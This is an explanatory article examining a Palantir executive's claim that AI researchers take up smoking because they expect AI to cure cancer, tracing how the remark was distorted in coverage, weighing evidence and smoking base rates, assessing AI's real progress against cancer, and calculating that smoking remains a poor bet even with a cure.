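Some writers also attributed a timetable to the researchers. In the exchange, Sankar said only that AI is "going to cure cancer", without saying when. Italiano's headline had AI curing cancer before the disease could kill the smokers. Amprazis attributed to Sankar the idea that researchers take it for granted that the treatments will be ready by the time their health suffers. The timetable makes the story more coherent, because a cure would have to arrive in time to help people who start smoking now. It also resembles Schiffmann's line about lung cancer, which was already circulating alongside Sankar's remark, and writers may have conflated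 the two.

Thubron, in TechSpot, called the researchers' machine god "Warhammer 40,000-like", after a science-fiction war game whose priests worship machines. The next day, Kuai Keji's article on 凤凰网 attributed the comparison to Sankar and explained the game to its readers. It also gave Thubron's medical objections in the same order, so Kuai Keji very probably worked from Thubron's article and mistook his joke for part of the interview.

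The same article finished a sentence that Sankar had abandoned. In the Chinese version, the imagined researcher says that he believes AI can cure cancer, "so I started smoking", which is probably what Sankar meant but not something he said.

IBTimes UK put "Flex", slang for showing off, in quotation marks in a headline that ended with "Palantir CTO Says", so readers would naturally take it for Sankar's word. He didn't use it in the exchange, though Thubron did when he described the story the same day. According to the article's summary, Sankar warned against hype that replaces medical proof. In the smoking passage, however, he complained that the delusion was obscuring what is happening with AI, and did not mention medical proof.

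In Hungary, PCWPlus quoted the same two X users as Pearl, but reported Fayaz Salim as saying he had become more relaxed "about smoking". Those two words weren't in his post as Pearl quoted it. They are a reasonable guess at his meaning, but they turn a vague remark about health into an admission about smoking.

Maxwell mistakenly wrote that Schiffmann had made his remark about lung cancer to Fortune. Schiffmann had made it to Business Insider, and Quiroz-Gutierrez had quoted it in Fortune with the words "told the outlet", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean Fortune. The error made Schiffmann's remark appear to have a second source and to be a new comment on Sankar's remark, when it was a month old.

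Maxwell also wrote that Sankar had "ridiculed the idea that AI will eventually cure cancer". This goes further than anything he said to Brennan. He mocked people who would start smoking because they expect a cure, and a person can think AI will help to cure cancer and still think that is mad. Her opening sentence was closer to what he said, because there she wrote that he applied "mass psychosis" to researchers who smoke to signal their belief.

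By the end of the week, Sankar had almost disappeared from coverage of his own claim. The writer in Klassekampen stated as fact that smoking had become a symbol of devotion to AI, quoted Schiffmann, and then introduced Sankar as someone unhappy about the trend, rather than as the person who had claimed it existed.

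## Is there evidence that AI researchers have taken up smoking?

Some people in the technology industry smoke, and at least one, who runs a start-up, says AI should have cured lung cancer by the time a smoker gets it. But no reporter covering Sankar's remark found an AI researcher who had taken up smoking for the reason Sankar gave. The other evidence comes from an investor, an X user and vending machines stocked with nicotine pouches. About 60 of Sankar's 2,000 researchers would probably smoke even if there were no trend.

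### The founders in Business Insider

The main evidence is a Business Insider article from September 2026, a month before Sankar spoke to Brennan. Its headline began "Silicon Smokers" and mentioned "the tech founders who think that cigarettes are their edge". Pearl quotes a passage describing "a strong counterculture" of smokers in an industry where many people prefer vapes and smokeless nicotine. Engineers chain-smoke to get through short bursts of intense programming, and founders smoke with their venture capital investors.

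The engineers are the group in this passage closest to AI researchers. Some engineers work on AI research, but the word also covers people who write payroll software, and the passage gives no numbers. Pearl calls it "particularly frenzied".

Founders' habits are a poor guide to researchers' habits. Being memorable helps a founder, who has to win over investors and interest strangers in a new company. A researcher at a large AI company has less need for it, with a salary and colleagues who can judge the work directly. Some founders used to be researchers, but a fashion among founders could easily fail to spread to researchers.

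Jake Jolis, a general partner at the Los Angeles firm Zeno Ventures, told Business Insider that founders who smoke can seem less concerned with pleasing venture capitalists, which may make them more appealing, according to Maxwell's report. He had invested in two founders who smoke and both had performed well, though he does not seek smokers out. Two founders are far too few to show that smoking goes with success. Like Sankar, Jolis was describing smoking as a signal, but as a signal that the founder doesn't need an investor's approval, which a founder in any industry could send.

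### Schiffmann and Fayaz Salim

Avi Schiffmann comes closest to the person Sankar described. He is the chief executive of Friend, which sells an AI pendant that texts its wearer. He talked to Business Insider about his own smoking and said that by the time a smoker gets lung cancer, "our AI robots are supposed to have cured that".

However, Schiffmann is an entrepreneur, and his line doesn't show that he started smoking because of AI or that he smokes to impress anyone who works on it. He could have started for any of the usual reasons and found the excuse later. He may not have been serious either, since people can say "supposed to" about things they suspect won't happen, and Pearl describes him as very good at getting attention.

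Another founder, Alex Cohen of the AI health-care app Hello Patient, told the Wall Street Journal that he had "accidentally got addicted" to nicotine pouches after putting a fridge of them in his Austin office. *Palantir and other tech companies are stocking offices with nicotine products* (Gioino, 2026) reports that when Fortune asked him about it, he said he had been "intentionally hyperbolic" and that the line was the sort of thing he says to be funny. Schiffmann may have been serious, but a founder's offhand remark to a reporter is weak evidence even of that founder's own habits.

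Mohammed Fayaz Salim, the X user who said the clip was true of him, sounded more sincere. In the words Pearl quotes, he mentions neither cigarettes nor a job in AI, though he was replying to a post about smoking. He is best counted as one person whose hopes for medicine have made him less careful.

He also volunteered, and people whom the story fit had more reason to reply to the clip than the many it didn't fit. A popular clip could easily attract one such reply even if the attitude is rare. He posted after Sankar had spoken, so he can't have been one of the people Sankar had in mind unless Sankar already knew him.

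### Where Sankar may have found the story

Pearl's suggestion that Sankar was drawing on the Business Insider article is a guess, but a good one, because the article contained both halves of his story. It called smoking "the new cignal", a pun on "signal", and quoted Schiffmann on the cure for lung cancer. Someone who read it in September and retold it from memory in October could easily have combined the two and turned the founders into researchers. If Sankar did this, his remark adds no evidence to what the article reported.

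Sankar could also have heard the story from someone in the industry. Palantir works with several AI companies, and a researcher who smokes might well joke about AI curing cancer without having read Schiffmann's joke. In that case, the remark would be based on at least one real researcher, though that person may have already smoked for years.

### Other reasons to smoke

Even if more researchers smoke now than a few years ago, their reasons may have nothing to do with curing cancer. Business Insider reported that some founders smoke partly to network. Maxwell explains that a cigarette break lets them talk to investors in a more relaxed setting than a formal meeting. A cigarette break would work equally well for a researcher who wants to know what another team is doing.

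The engineers in the article smoke to keep going while they write code, which is an old use of nicotine. Others smoke to stand out in an industry where many people try to optimise their health.

Some smokers had the habit before they moved to Silicon Valley. Business Insider noted that smoking has remained relatively common in Europe and Asia, and that people from both have moved there for technology jobs. A passer-by who sees a researcher smoking outside a San Francisco laboratory might think she is part of a new trend, even if she has smoked since she was a student in Lyon.

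Vaping could lead some people to smoke cigarettes for the first time. Rogelberg (2026), in *Vaping was supposed to get people off smoking*, reports that some e-cigarette users are switching to cigarettes to try to quit vaping. If this is happening in an industry where vaping is popular, a colleague could truthfully say that several researchers had recently started smoking, even if their reasons had nothing to do with cancer research.

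There has also been talk of a smoking revival well beyond Silicon Valley. *Is Gen Z actually smoking more?*, an August article by Kovac in Scientific American, reports that smoking has increased in films and on television and that "cigfluencers" have emerged, but that lags in the data make it unclear whether people are smoking more. Young AI researchers see the same films as everyone else, so any rise in smoking among them could be part of a wider trend.

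A researcher might smoke for one of these reasons, such as to socialize, and still, when a friend objects, joke that AI will cure cancer. Someone who overheard only the joke could come to believe Sankar's explanation.

### The nicotine pouches at Palantir

The best-documented nicotine habit in the technology industry is at Palantir. Gioino reports that two nicotine start-ups, Lucy and Sesh, installed the vending machines in Palantir's Washington office, and Palantir pays for the pouches, which employees and guests can take. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale's investment firm, 8VC, put $40 million into Sesh.

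A nicotine pouch is about the size of a piece of chewing gum and contains nicotine powder, sweeteners and flavouring in cellulose, a plant fibre. The user tucks it between the gum and the cheek, and the nicotine passes into the blood. It contains no tobacco leaf, and the user doesn't burn anything or inhale smoke. Pouches can still be addictive, and Jennifer Cofer of the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas warned that they are not the best choice for someone who wants to be free of addiction.

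This difference matters because smoke is the main reason cigarettes cause lung cancer. A researcher who wanted to show faith in a future cure would have to choose cigarettes. Using pouches would suggest almost the opposite, since many people choose them to get nicotine without smoke. Lonsdale told Fortune that this drew him to Sesh.

The machines therefore show that some technology workers want nicotine, but not that they smoke. The people using them are Palantir's staff and visitors, not researchers at the companies building AGI. The motive can also be ordinary, since Gioino reports that companies stock pouches to make employees more productive. It would be wrong to conclude from the machines that Palantir's engineers had found a machine god.

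### How many researchers would smoke anyway?

It helps to know how common smoking already is among people like AI researchers before looking for a special reason why they smoke.

In 2025, 9.1% of American adults smoked cigarettes, according to preliminary figures from the National Health Interview Survey, a large government survey (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, *Early Release of Selected Estimates*, 2026). That is a record low, down from 42% in the mid-1960s (ABC News, *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low*, 2026). A Gallup poll reported in August put the rate at 11%, matching Gallup's own record low (Brenan, *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low*, 2026). So there was no sign by last summer that smoking was rising again nationally.

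The New York Times was already reporting a smoking comeback in January 2022, in an article Pearl links to. The official smoking rate has since fallen below 10% for the first time.

Graduates smoke much less than other people. *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults* (Agaku, 2026) uses the government survey for 2024, the latest year for which Agaku could break down the results by education. In that survey, 4.2% of people whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree smoked cigarettes, as did 2.9% of people who had been to graduate school. The survey counts nicotine pouches separately, as smokeless tobacco, so they don't raise these figures.

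The closest rates for California and for computing jobs are rougher matches. Agaku gives 7.4% for the western United States, which includes Nevada and Wyoming as well as California. He gives 6.9% for a group of industries that includes banking and waste management as well as information and technical services. The table applies each of his rates to 2,000 people, Sankar's figure for the number of AI researchers in the country.

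| Group of US adults | Cigarette smokers in 2024 | Expected among 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Went to graduate school | 2.9% | 58 |
| Bachelor's degree | 4.2% | 84 |
| Work in finance, information or professional services | 6.9% | 138 |
| Live in the West | 7.4% | 148 |
| All adults | 9.9% | 198 |

The graduate-school rate is probably the best match, since many AI researchers have a doctorate or a master's degree. It gives 2,000 × 0.029 = 58 smokers, or between 46 and 68 with the survey's margin of error. We would expect about that many even if nobody had ever suggested that AI could cure cancer.

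So anyone who knows many researchers probably knows some who smoke. At this rate, a random group of 100 people would include about three smokers, and there is a 95% chance it would include at least one. If Sankar had 20 smokers in mind when he said "so many", that is fewer than the base rate predicts for the whole field. About 124 researchers would have to take up smoking just to match the 2025 rate among Americans.

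The true base rate could be higher or lower than 2.9%. It may be higher because some researchers come from countries where smoking is common, and because many are men, who smoke more than women in the survey (11.5% against 8.4%). High incomes probably lower it, although the low rate among graduates already reflects some of that effect. If the rate were twice as high, the field would have 116 smokers without any trend toward smoking.

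The survey would also miss some of the newest smokers, because it counts people as current smokers only if they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives and now smoke every day or some days. Agaku found that people who smoke on some days average 3.2 packs a month, or about 64 cigarettes. A beginner who smoked that much would take about seven weeks to reach 100, and someone who shares an occasional cigarette at parties might take years. If researchers took up smoking this summer as a social gesture, many of them would still count as non-smokers.

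Such a small trend wouldn't show up in national figures anyway. If all 2,000 researchers started smoking tomorrow, the rate for American adults would rise by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Falling rates therefore don't refute Sankar's claim, but he would need evidence about researchers in particular to support it. A short anonymous survey of staff at a few AI companies could show who smokes, when they started and why. When they started matters most, because 58 smokers who all began at university would be no evidence for his claim.

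### Other choices people attribute to AI

There is better evidence that expectations about AI have changed how some people plan their lives. The Atlantic reported in August 2025 that Nate Soares does not put money into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the magazine that he expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people are still here.

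Unlike the smoking story, these reports name people in the field and include their own explanations of their choices. They make it more believable that someone who works on AI would let a forecast override ordinary prudence. But the two men's job is to warn the public about AI, so they are hardly typical of researchers. Soares is also acting on fear, because he doesn't expect to reach old age, whereas Sankar's smoker expects to get there with the help of a cure.

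Elon Musk made the hopeful version of the argument on a podcast in January 2026, when he advised people not to worry about saving for retirement in ten or twenty years' time, because it wouldn't matter. He is rich enough to be comfortable in old age even if he is wrong, and his advice doesn't show that anyone has followed it.

Not saving is also a much easier choice than smoking. People who don't save have more money to spend now, and if they stop believing the forecast, they can start saving again next month. Plenty of people who don't save have no opinion about AI, so even if a survey found that many researchers had no pension, the surveyors would still need to ask them why.

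## How close is AI to curing cancer?

AI helps radiologists find some cancers earlier and helps chemists design drugs, but it is not close to a general cure. By August 2026 no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market, according to the AI publication Transformer. A cure for most cancers within ten years is possible but unlikely, mainly because doctors need years to find out whether a treatment works in people. Still, the heads of two leading AI companies have publicly said something close to what Sankar claimed the researchers who smoke believe.

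### What the forecasters have said

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He told CBS's "60 Minutes" in April 2025 that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might reduce the years to months or even weeks. In February 2026 he made a vaguer prediction with a later date, a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune.

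*Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an August post that AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that he said much the same in September, after Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes. Both statements came before Sankar's interview, so a researcher who believed in an imminent cure could have been taking Amodei at his word. But a forecast that AI could help cure most diseases is a weak reason to risk lung cancer, which may not be among them.

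By November he sounded more certain. In a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, he said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called this impossible.

Amodei was selling shares at the time, which is a reason to give more weight to what he said in the summer. On 15 August he had written that the promise to cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he saw "early glimmers" in biology and vowed not to make empty promises in the meantime.

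In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies, compared the November video to Elizabeth Holmes's claims. The comparison is unfair because Holmes went to prison for deceiving investors about what her blood-testing company could already do, whereas Amodei was making a forecast, and people can see whether it comes true.

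### Why they expect fast progress

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing, account for much of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make many more of them. He wrote that AI could supply millions of such researchers, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would design experiments and direct laboratory work as well as analyse data. He guessed that they could make discoveries at least ten times as fast, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He did not suggest a hundred times as fast because experiments and clinical trials take time.

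His forecasts about AI itself have held up well. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models had gone from the level of a smart high-school student to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work roughly when he expected. They have since gone much further. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a computer-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, and it got the right final answer to 49.

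Someone who watched all this from inside an AI company could reasonably conclude that experts tend to underestimate what comes next. But that does not mean AI will cure cancer the way it proves theorems. A computer can check a proof in hours, and the proof is then finished. Testing a cancer drug requires patients and takes up most of the development time.

### Why cancer is harder

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, made the fullest case against the forecasts in her March 2026 essay *AI vs Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026). Her institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI, so she has a reason to doubt its benefits. But she is hopeful about narrower AI tools for medicine, and most of her argument is about biology.

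She explained it in a podcast interview with the Center for Humane Technology. She said an AI system can reason from known rules in mathematics and physics, but biology has no such first principles, and even a planet covered in computer chips could not simulate a minute of a human body from its physics. The second point is weaker than it seems, because AlphaFold learned patterns from examples without simulating the physics of protein folding, and an AI system might learn useful things about tumours in the same way.

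But an AI system would need examples to learn from. AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and structures that biologists around the world had deposited over decades in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. Transformer points out that there is no "Cancer Data Bank". Hospitals keep records in incompatible forms, and nobody wrote down many of the things an AI system would need. Some are very hard to record. A doctor can take a biopsy to see why a tumour has stopped responding to a drug, but measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so the biopsy shows a few cells at one moment and not how they changed.

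Cancer is also more than 200 diseases, and parts of the same tumour can behave differently. A treatment that cures one patient may do nothing for the next. AI could help by making drug discovery cheaper, which would make it worthwhile to develop drugs for small groups of patients. Szalay, in a chapter for the OECD, expects this to be arguably AI's largest benefit, and cites an estimate that a fifth of cancers are rare. But so many diseases will probably need hundreds of separate treatments, each with its own trials.

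Javorsky also argues that medicine does not lack intelligence. There are more trained scientists than laboratory positions, she said, and medical knowledge doubles every 73 days by some estimates, while the number of new treatments has stayed flat. This argument is weaker, because a count of papers is a poor measure of insight, and American regulators have approved nearly twice as many new drugs a year in the past decade as in the 2000s. Her figure for mice is a bigger problem for the forecasters. Over 90% of the treatments that work in mice fail in people, so an AI system that learned mainly from laboratory experiments could become very good at finding mouse treatments that don't help people.

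Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, doubts that AI will soon cure cancer, even though he has more to gain than most from faster drug discovery. In March, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reported his view that language models were "not particularly good" at biology or chemistry. He said predicting a protein's structure was perhaps a thousandth of the problems in drug discovery, and he expected more from narrow models trained on biological data. His view of language models may already be out of date, given how much they have improved since. In November, replying to Amodei's video, Ricks emphasised other obstacles. He found the vision appealing but unlikely, because there are still large gaps in what people know about biology and because reliable evidence has to come from randomised trials in humans, according to *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症* (2026),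 from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Better models would do little to reduce the need for those trials.

### From a target to an approved drug

A drug usually starts with a target, most often a protein that contributes to the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve the molecule, and test it in cells and animals before testing it in people. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimated how long each stage takes, partly from Eli Lilly's records. Its figures are old, but they are close to the ten years or more that people in the industry still quote.

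| Stage | What happens | Typical length | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Chemists find and improve a molecule | 4.5 years | Shorten it a great deal |
| Preclinical tests | Researchers test safety in cells and animals | 1 year | Predict some toxic effects |
| Phase 1 | A few people take it, to find a safe dose | 1.5 years | Little |
| Phase 2 | Doctors look for signs that it works | 2.5 years | Help choose suitable patients |
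| Phase 3 | Doctors compare it with existing treatment | 2.5 years | Help choose patients and measures |
| Review and launch | Regulators examine the evidence | 1.5 years | Speed up the paperwork |

The total is 13.5 years, and eight of them come after the first person takes the drug. Hassabis's ten years must therefore include the trials, although he spoke of "designing" a drug. Even if AI could design one in a week, the other stages would take most of a decade. Fiona Marshall, head of biomedical research at Novartis, thinks AI could eventually save about five years of discovery but cannot bypass safety trials in humans, according to Fortune (2026). With that saving, developing a drug would take about 8.5 years.

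The pharmacologist David Siderovski told Fortune (2025) that most AI drug companies have so far tried to speed up only one small part of the process, such as screening molecules. Constantin reports that Anthropic's founders say in their letter to investors that the company's AI can cut the time it takes to write clinical trial reports from months to minutes. This saves time, but it doesn't shorten the years that patients spend in the trial.

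Amodei's deadline of "less than a decade" from November 2026 means before the end of 2036. At the usual pace, a treatment would have to enter human trials by late 2028 to reach patients by then. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so researchers would need many good candidates in the next two years, unless the trials became faster.

Amodei thinks trials can be faster. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs work only slightly better than old ones, and that regulators should prepare for AI-designed treatments that work very well. The arithmetic partly supports him. Statisticians estimate that, to reliably detect a difference between two treatments, a trial must record 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *h*)² deaths, where *h* is the death rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the old one. Suppose median survival on the old drug is 12 months. If the new drug raises it to 15 months,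 *h* is about 0.8 and the trial must record about 630 deaths. If the new drug raises it to 60 months, *h* is about 0.2 and the trial must record about 12.

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, told Transformer that making a drug more likely to work does not speed up proving that it works. Proof can come faster if the drug is good enough, but she is right about cures. A trial can show within a year that patients are living longer, but not that their cancer won't come back. Doctors have to wait five years to know how many people stay free of cancer for that long.

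The lung cancer drug osimertinib illustrates both points. AstraZeneca took it from its first patient in 2013 to American approval in 2015, without today's AI. Approval came that quickly because the drug plainly shrank tumours with a particular mutation. Soria and colleagues (2018) later gave it to patients as their first treatment, and half of them went at least about 19 months before their cancer got worse. Osimertinib was a valuable advance, but it does not cure advanced lung cancer.

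The usual counterexample is COVID-19 vaccines, which companies tested in under a year. Javorsky replies that those trials could produce results quickly because people show symptoms within days of catching the virus, and that scientists had already spent over a decade on the underlying technology. Researchers might shorten cancer trials by measuring a blood marker that reliably predicts survival, and AI could help find one. But they would first need trials that followed patients long enough to show that the marker predicts survival.

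### AI-designed drugs so far

Zovegalisib, from the American company Relay Therapeutics, may be the furthest along of the cancer drugs designed with AI. Relay used both computer simulations of how the drug's target protein moves and machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on how strictly one uses the term. The drug blocks a mutated protein that is common in breast cancer. Relay began a phase 3 trial in 2025, after an earlier trial in which half the patients went about ten months before their cancer grew. If the drug succeeds, it will give more time only to breast cancer patients with that mutation.

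Moderna's personalised cancer vaccine uses an algorithm to help choose which of a patient's tumour mutations to target. When the vaccine made headlines in August, some people in Silicon Valley presented it as AI's discovery. Transformer calls crediting AI "a huge stretch", because developers had worked on the vaccine for years and begun human trials before ChatGPT existed. Biomedical researchers have long made routine use of this kind of machine learning, and its successes are weak evidence of what superintelligence would do.

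Better evidence of what AI can contribute comes from outside cancer. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), Xu and colleagues gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is promising, but the trial was mainly a test of safety and had only about 18 people in each group, so a larger trial could easily find a smaller benefit.

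None of this refutes the forecasters, who are mostly talking about systems that do not exist yet. If drugs take a decade to develop, today's AI models could be producing excellent candidates that nobody will hear of until the 2030s. But the forecasters' confidence rests on how well AI does at other things rather than on a record in medicine. Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, made a more modest forecast. He told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer by itself but will be a critical part of how people do.

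### Finding cancer earlier

AI's strongest results are in detecting cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the usual practice in Europe. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest.

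In a screening trial, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced their reading workload by 44%. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often aggressive ones that a scan missed. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, about 1.55 per thousand women against 1.76, although chance could explain the difference.

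This is very good evidence that AI makes screening better and cheaper, but the trial did not measure whether fewer women died, and some of the extra cancers may have grown too slowly to harm anyone. Mammography suits AI unusually well, as Javorsky says, because hospitals have huge collections of images that radiologists have already labelled. Lung scans have some of the same advantages. Angelo mentions Sybil, an AI model from 2023 that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years. A high score gives doctors a reason to scan the patient again sooner, but they still have to treat any cancer they find.

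Earlier detection can also raise five-year survival rates without helping anyone live longer. A man whose lung cancer will kill him at 70 whatever his doctors do counts as dying within five years if they find it when he is 67, but as a five-year survivor if a better scan finds it when he is 64. Early detection often does save lives, because surgeons can remove a small tumour completely, but a rise in survival rates does not prove that it has.

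### Lung cancer today

*Cancer statistics, 2026*, by Siegel and colleagues, puts the five-year survival rate for lung cancer in the United States at 28%, adjusted for deaths from other causes. The rate was 15% in the mid-1990s. For people whose cancer has already spread to distant parts of the body, it has risen from 2% to 10%.

Better drugs account for some of that. Reck and colleagues (2021) compared chemotherapy with pembrolizumab, which helps the immune system attack tumours, in patients with advanced disease whose tumours were especially likely to respond. After five years, 32% of those who started on pembrolizumab were alive, against 16% of those who started on chemotherapy. Solomon and colleagues (2024) studied lorlatinib, a pill for tumours with a change in a gene called ALK. They found that 60% of patients who took it had gone five years without their cancer getting worse, against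 8% on an older drug. Only about one lung cancer in twenty has this change, and it is most common in people who have smoked little or never.

Some of these patients may turn out to be cured, meaning their cancer will never return, but doctors hesitate to use the word while patients are still taking the drug or could still relapse years later. Surgery already cures many people with lung cancer when doctors find it early. "Curing cancer" could therefore mean curing a larger share of patients each year, and the Johns Hopkins cancer centre predicts "far more cures" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI UNLOCKED*. This is much more plausible than cancer disappearing by 2036.

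Five-year survival for lung cancer rose by 13 percentage points in about 22 years, or 0.6 points a year. If AI made progress ten times as fast starting tomorrow, as Amodei's essay suggests it could, and kept this up for ten years, survival would reach about 87%. About one patient in eight would still die of lung cancer within five years of diagnosis. This rough calculation assumes steady progress, and one great discovery could raise survival faster.

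## Would taking up smoking make sense as a bet or a signal?

Even a certain cure for cancer would not make smoking safe, because most people killed by smoking die of something else. Lifelong smokers lose about ten years of life on average, and a cure for cancer would restore only about three of those years. Smoking is also a poor way to show faith in AI, since people smoke for many other reasons and someone without that faith can smoke for a few years with little harm.

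### What smoking does to a lifespan

*21st-Century Hazards of Smoking and Benefits of Cessation in the United States* (Jha, Ramasundarahettige and colleagues, 2013) found that American smokers lost more than ten years of life compared with people who had never smoked. *Smoking Cessation and Short- and Longer-Term Mortality* (Cho, Brill and colleagues, 2024) pooled records of nearly 1.5 million adults in four countries and put the loss at 12 to 13 years, so ten years is a fairly cautious figure.

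Jha (2020), in *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, explains that the average loss of ten years of life combines smokers who lose nothing with smokers who lose a great deal. Smoking eventually kills at least half of those who keep smoking, and those it kills in middle age lose 20 to 25 years.

These figures are for people who start early in adult life and never quit. A researcher who starts at 30 probably runs a smaller risk. Jha compares a person who smokes a pack a day from age 15 to 45 with one who smokes two packs a day from 30 to 45. They smoke the same number of cigarettes, but the one who started at 15 is far more likely to get lung cancer. Starting late still isn't safe. Men in India tend to start later and smoke less, but those who smoke cigarettes lose about a decade of life.

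How much a cancer cure would help depends on how many of these deaths are from cancer. *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates* models an American population in which everyone smokes and another in which nobody does. Lung cancer causes 14% to 15% of deaths among the smokers and 2% to 3% among the non-smokers. Multiplying these shares by the model's death rates suggests that lung cancer accounts for about a quarter of the extra deaths among smokers. Smoking also causes cancers of the throat, bladder, pancreas and other organs, so a third is a reasonable estimate for all cancers together. Most of the rest are from heart disease, strokes and chronic lung disease.

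Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop. Cigarette smoking in the United States levelled off after 1950, but lung cancer deaths among American men did not peak until after 1990. Heart disease can come much sooner, because smoking makes blood vessels spasm and speeds the build-up of fatty plaques in the arteries. Jha estimates that among male smokers aged 35 to 54, about three-quarters of deaths from coronary heart disease would not have happened if the smokers had died of it at the same rate as non-smokers.

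People who quit smoking before 40 avoid more than 90% of the extra risk of death from continuing to smoke, and people who quit before 30 avoid nearly all of it. Quitting at 40 gains about nine of the ten years of life that smokers lose, while quitting at 60 gains about four.

### The expected loss with a cure

Let *L* be the years of life that a lifelong smoker loses on average, *c* the share of that loss due to cancer, and *p* the probability that a cure arrives in time. A cancer cure can save only the years that cancer would have taken, which is *L* × *c*, and it saves them only with probability *p*. The expected loss is therefore

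*L* − *Lpc* = *L*(1 − *pc*).

With *L* = 10 and *c* = 1/3, a smoker would still expect to lose 6.7 years if a cancer cure were certain, and 8.3 years if the chance of a cure were 50%. The table's last column covers the case where AI cures much more than cancer, on the generous assumption that the cures would prevent 90% of the loss.

| Chance that the cure comes in time | Years lost if AI cures only cancer | Years lost if AI cures nearly everything smoking causes |
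|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 6.7 | 1.0 |

The formula treats cancer's share of the deaths as its share of the lost years, although some diseases kill earlier than others. It also assumes that a patient cured of cancer gets back all the years that cancer would have taken, but a smoker cured of lung cancer at 60 may still die at 63 of a heart attack caused by smoking. A cancer cure would therefore probably save less than the table suggests. The formula counts only deaths, so it leaves out years of breathlessness and the ordeal of having even a curable cancer.

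For someone who starts at 30, *L* may be well below ten, which would shrink every figure in the table but leave the proportions the same. A guaranteed cancer cure would still leave two-thirds of the loss, or half of it if cancer accounted for as much as half.

### The best case for the believer

A believer can fairly object that the forecasts cover more than cancer. Amodei's November prediction included heart disease, and an AI system able to cure most cancers could probably do a lot for damaged arteries and lungs too. In that case the last column applies, and a 90% chance of success reduces the expected loss to about two years.

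The bet also looks better because lung cancer usually develops long after a person starts smoking. A researcher who starts at 28 in 2026 will turn 60 in 2058. A cure for most cancers by 2036 is unlikely, but one by the 2050s is much more plausible and might still come in time for her. She could therefore think her chances are good without accepting the most ambitious forecasts.

She could also plan to quit at 40 if the cures had not arrived by then. This would limit her loss to about a year of life, but almost all of her protection would come from quitting rather than from AI. Her plan also depends on being able to stop. Kleinjan, van den Eijnden and colleagues (2006), in *Excuses to continue smoking*, surveyed 367 Dutch smokers twice, eight months apart. In the second survey, 103 reported at least one attempt to quit, but only 34 had quit. Most of the 367 had not been planning to stop soon,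 so a determined researcher might do better. Even so, nicotine makes it hard to keep a promise to quit in twelve years' time.

Even with all this in its favour, smoking is an odd bet. A poker player who goes all in can win other players' chips, but a smoker who is right about AI ends up, at best, as healthy as a non-smoker. The non-smoker would benefit from the cure too, since people who have never smoked also get cancer. A believer who takes up smoking is therefore risking her health for nothing, unless she enjoys it or gains something else from it.

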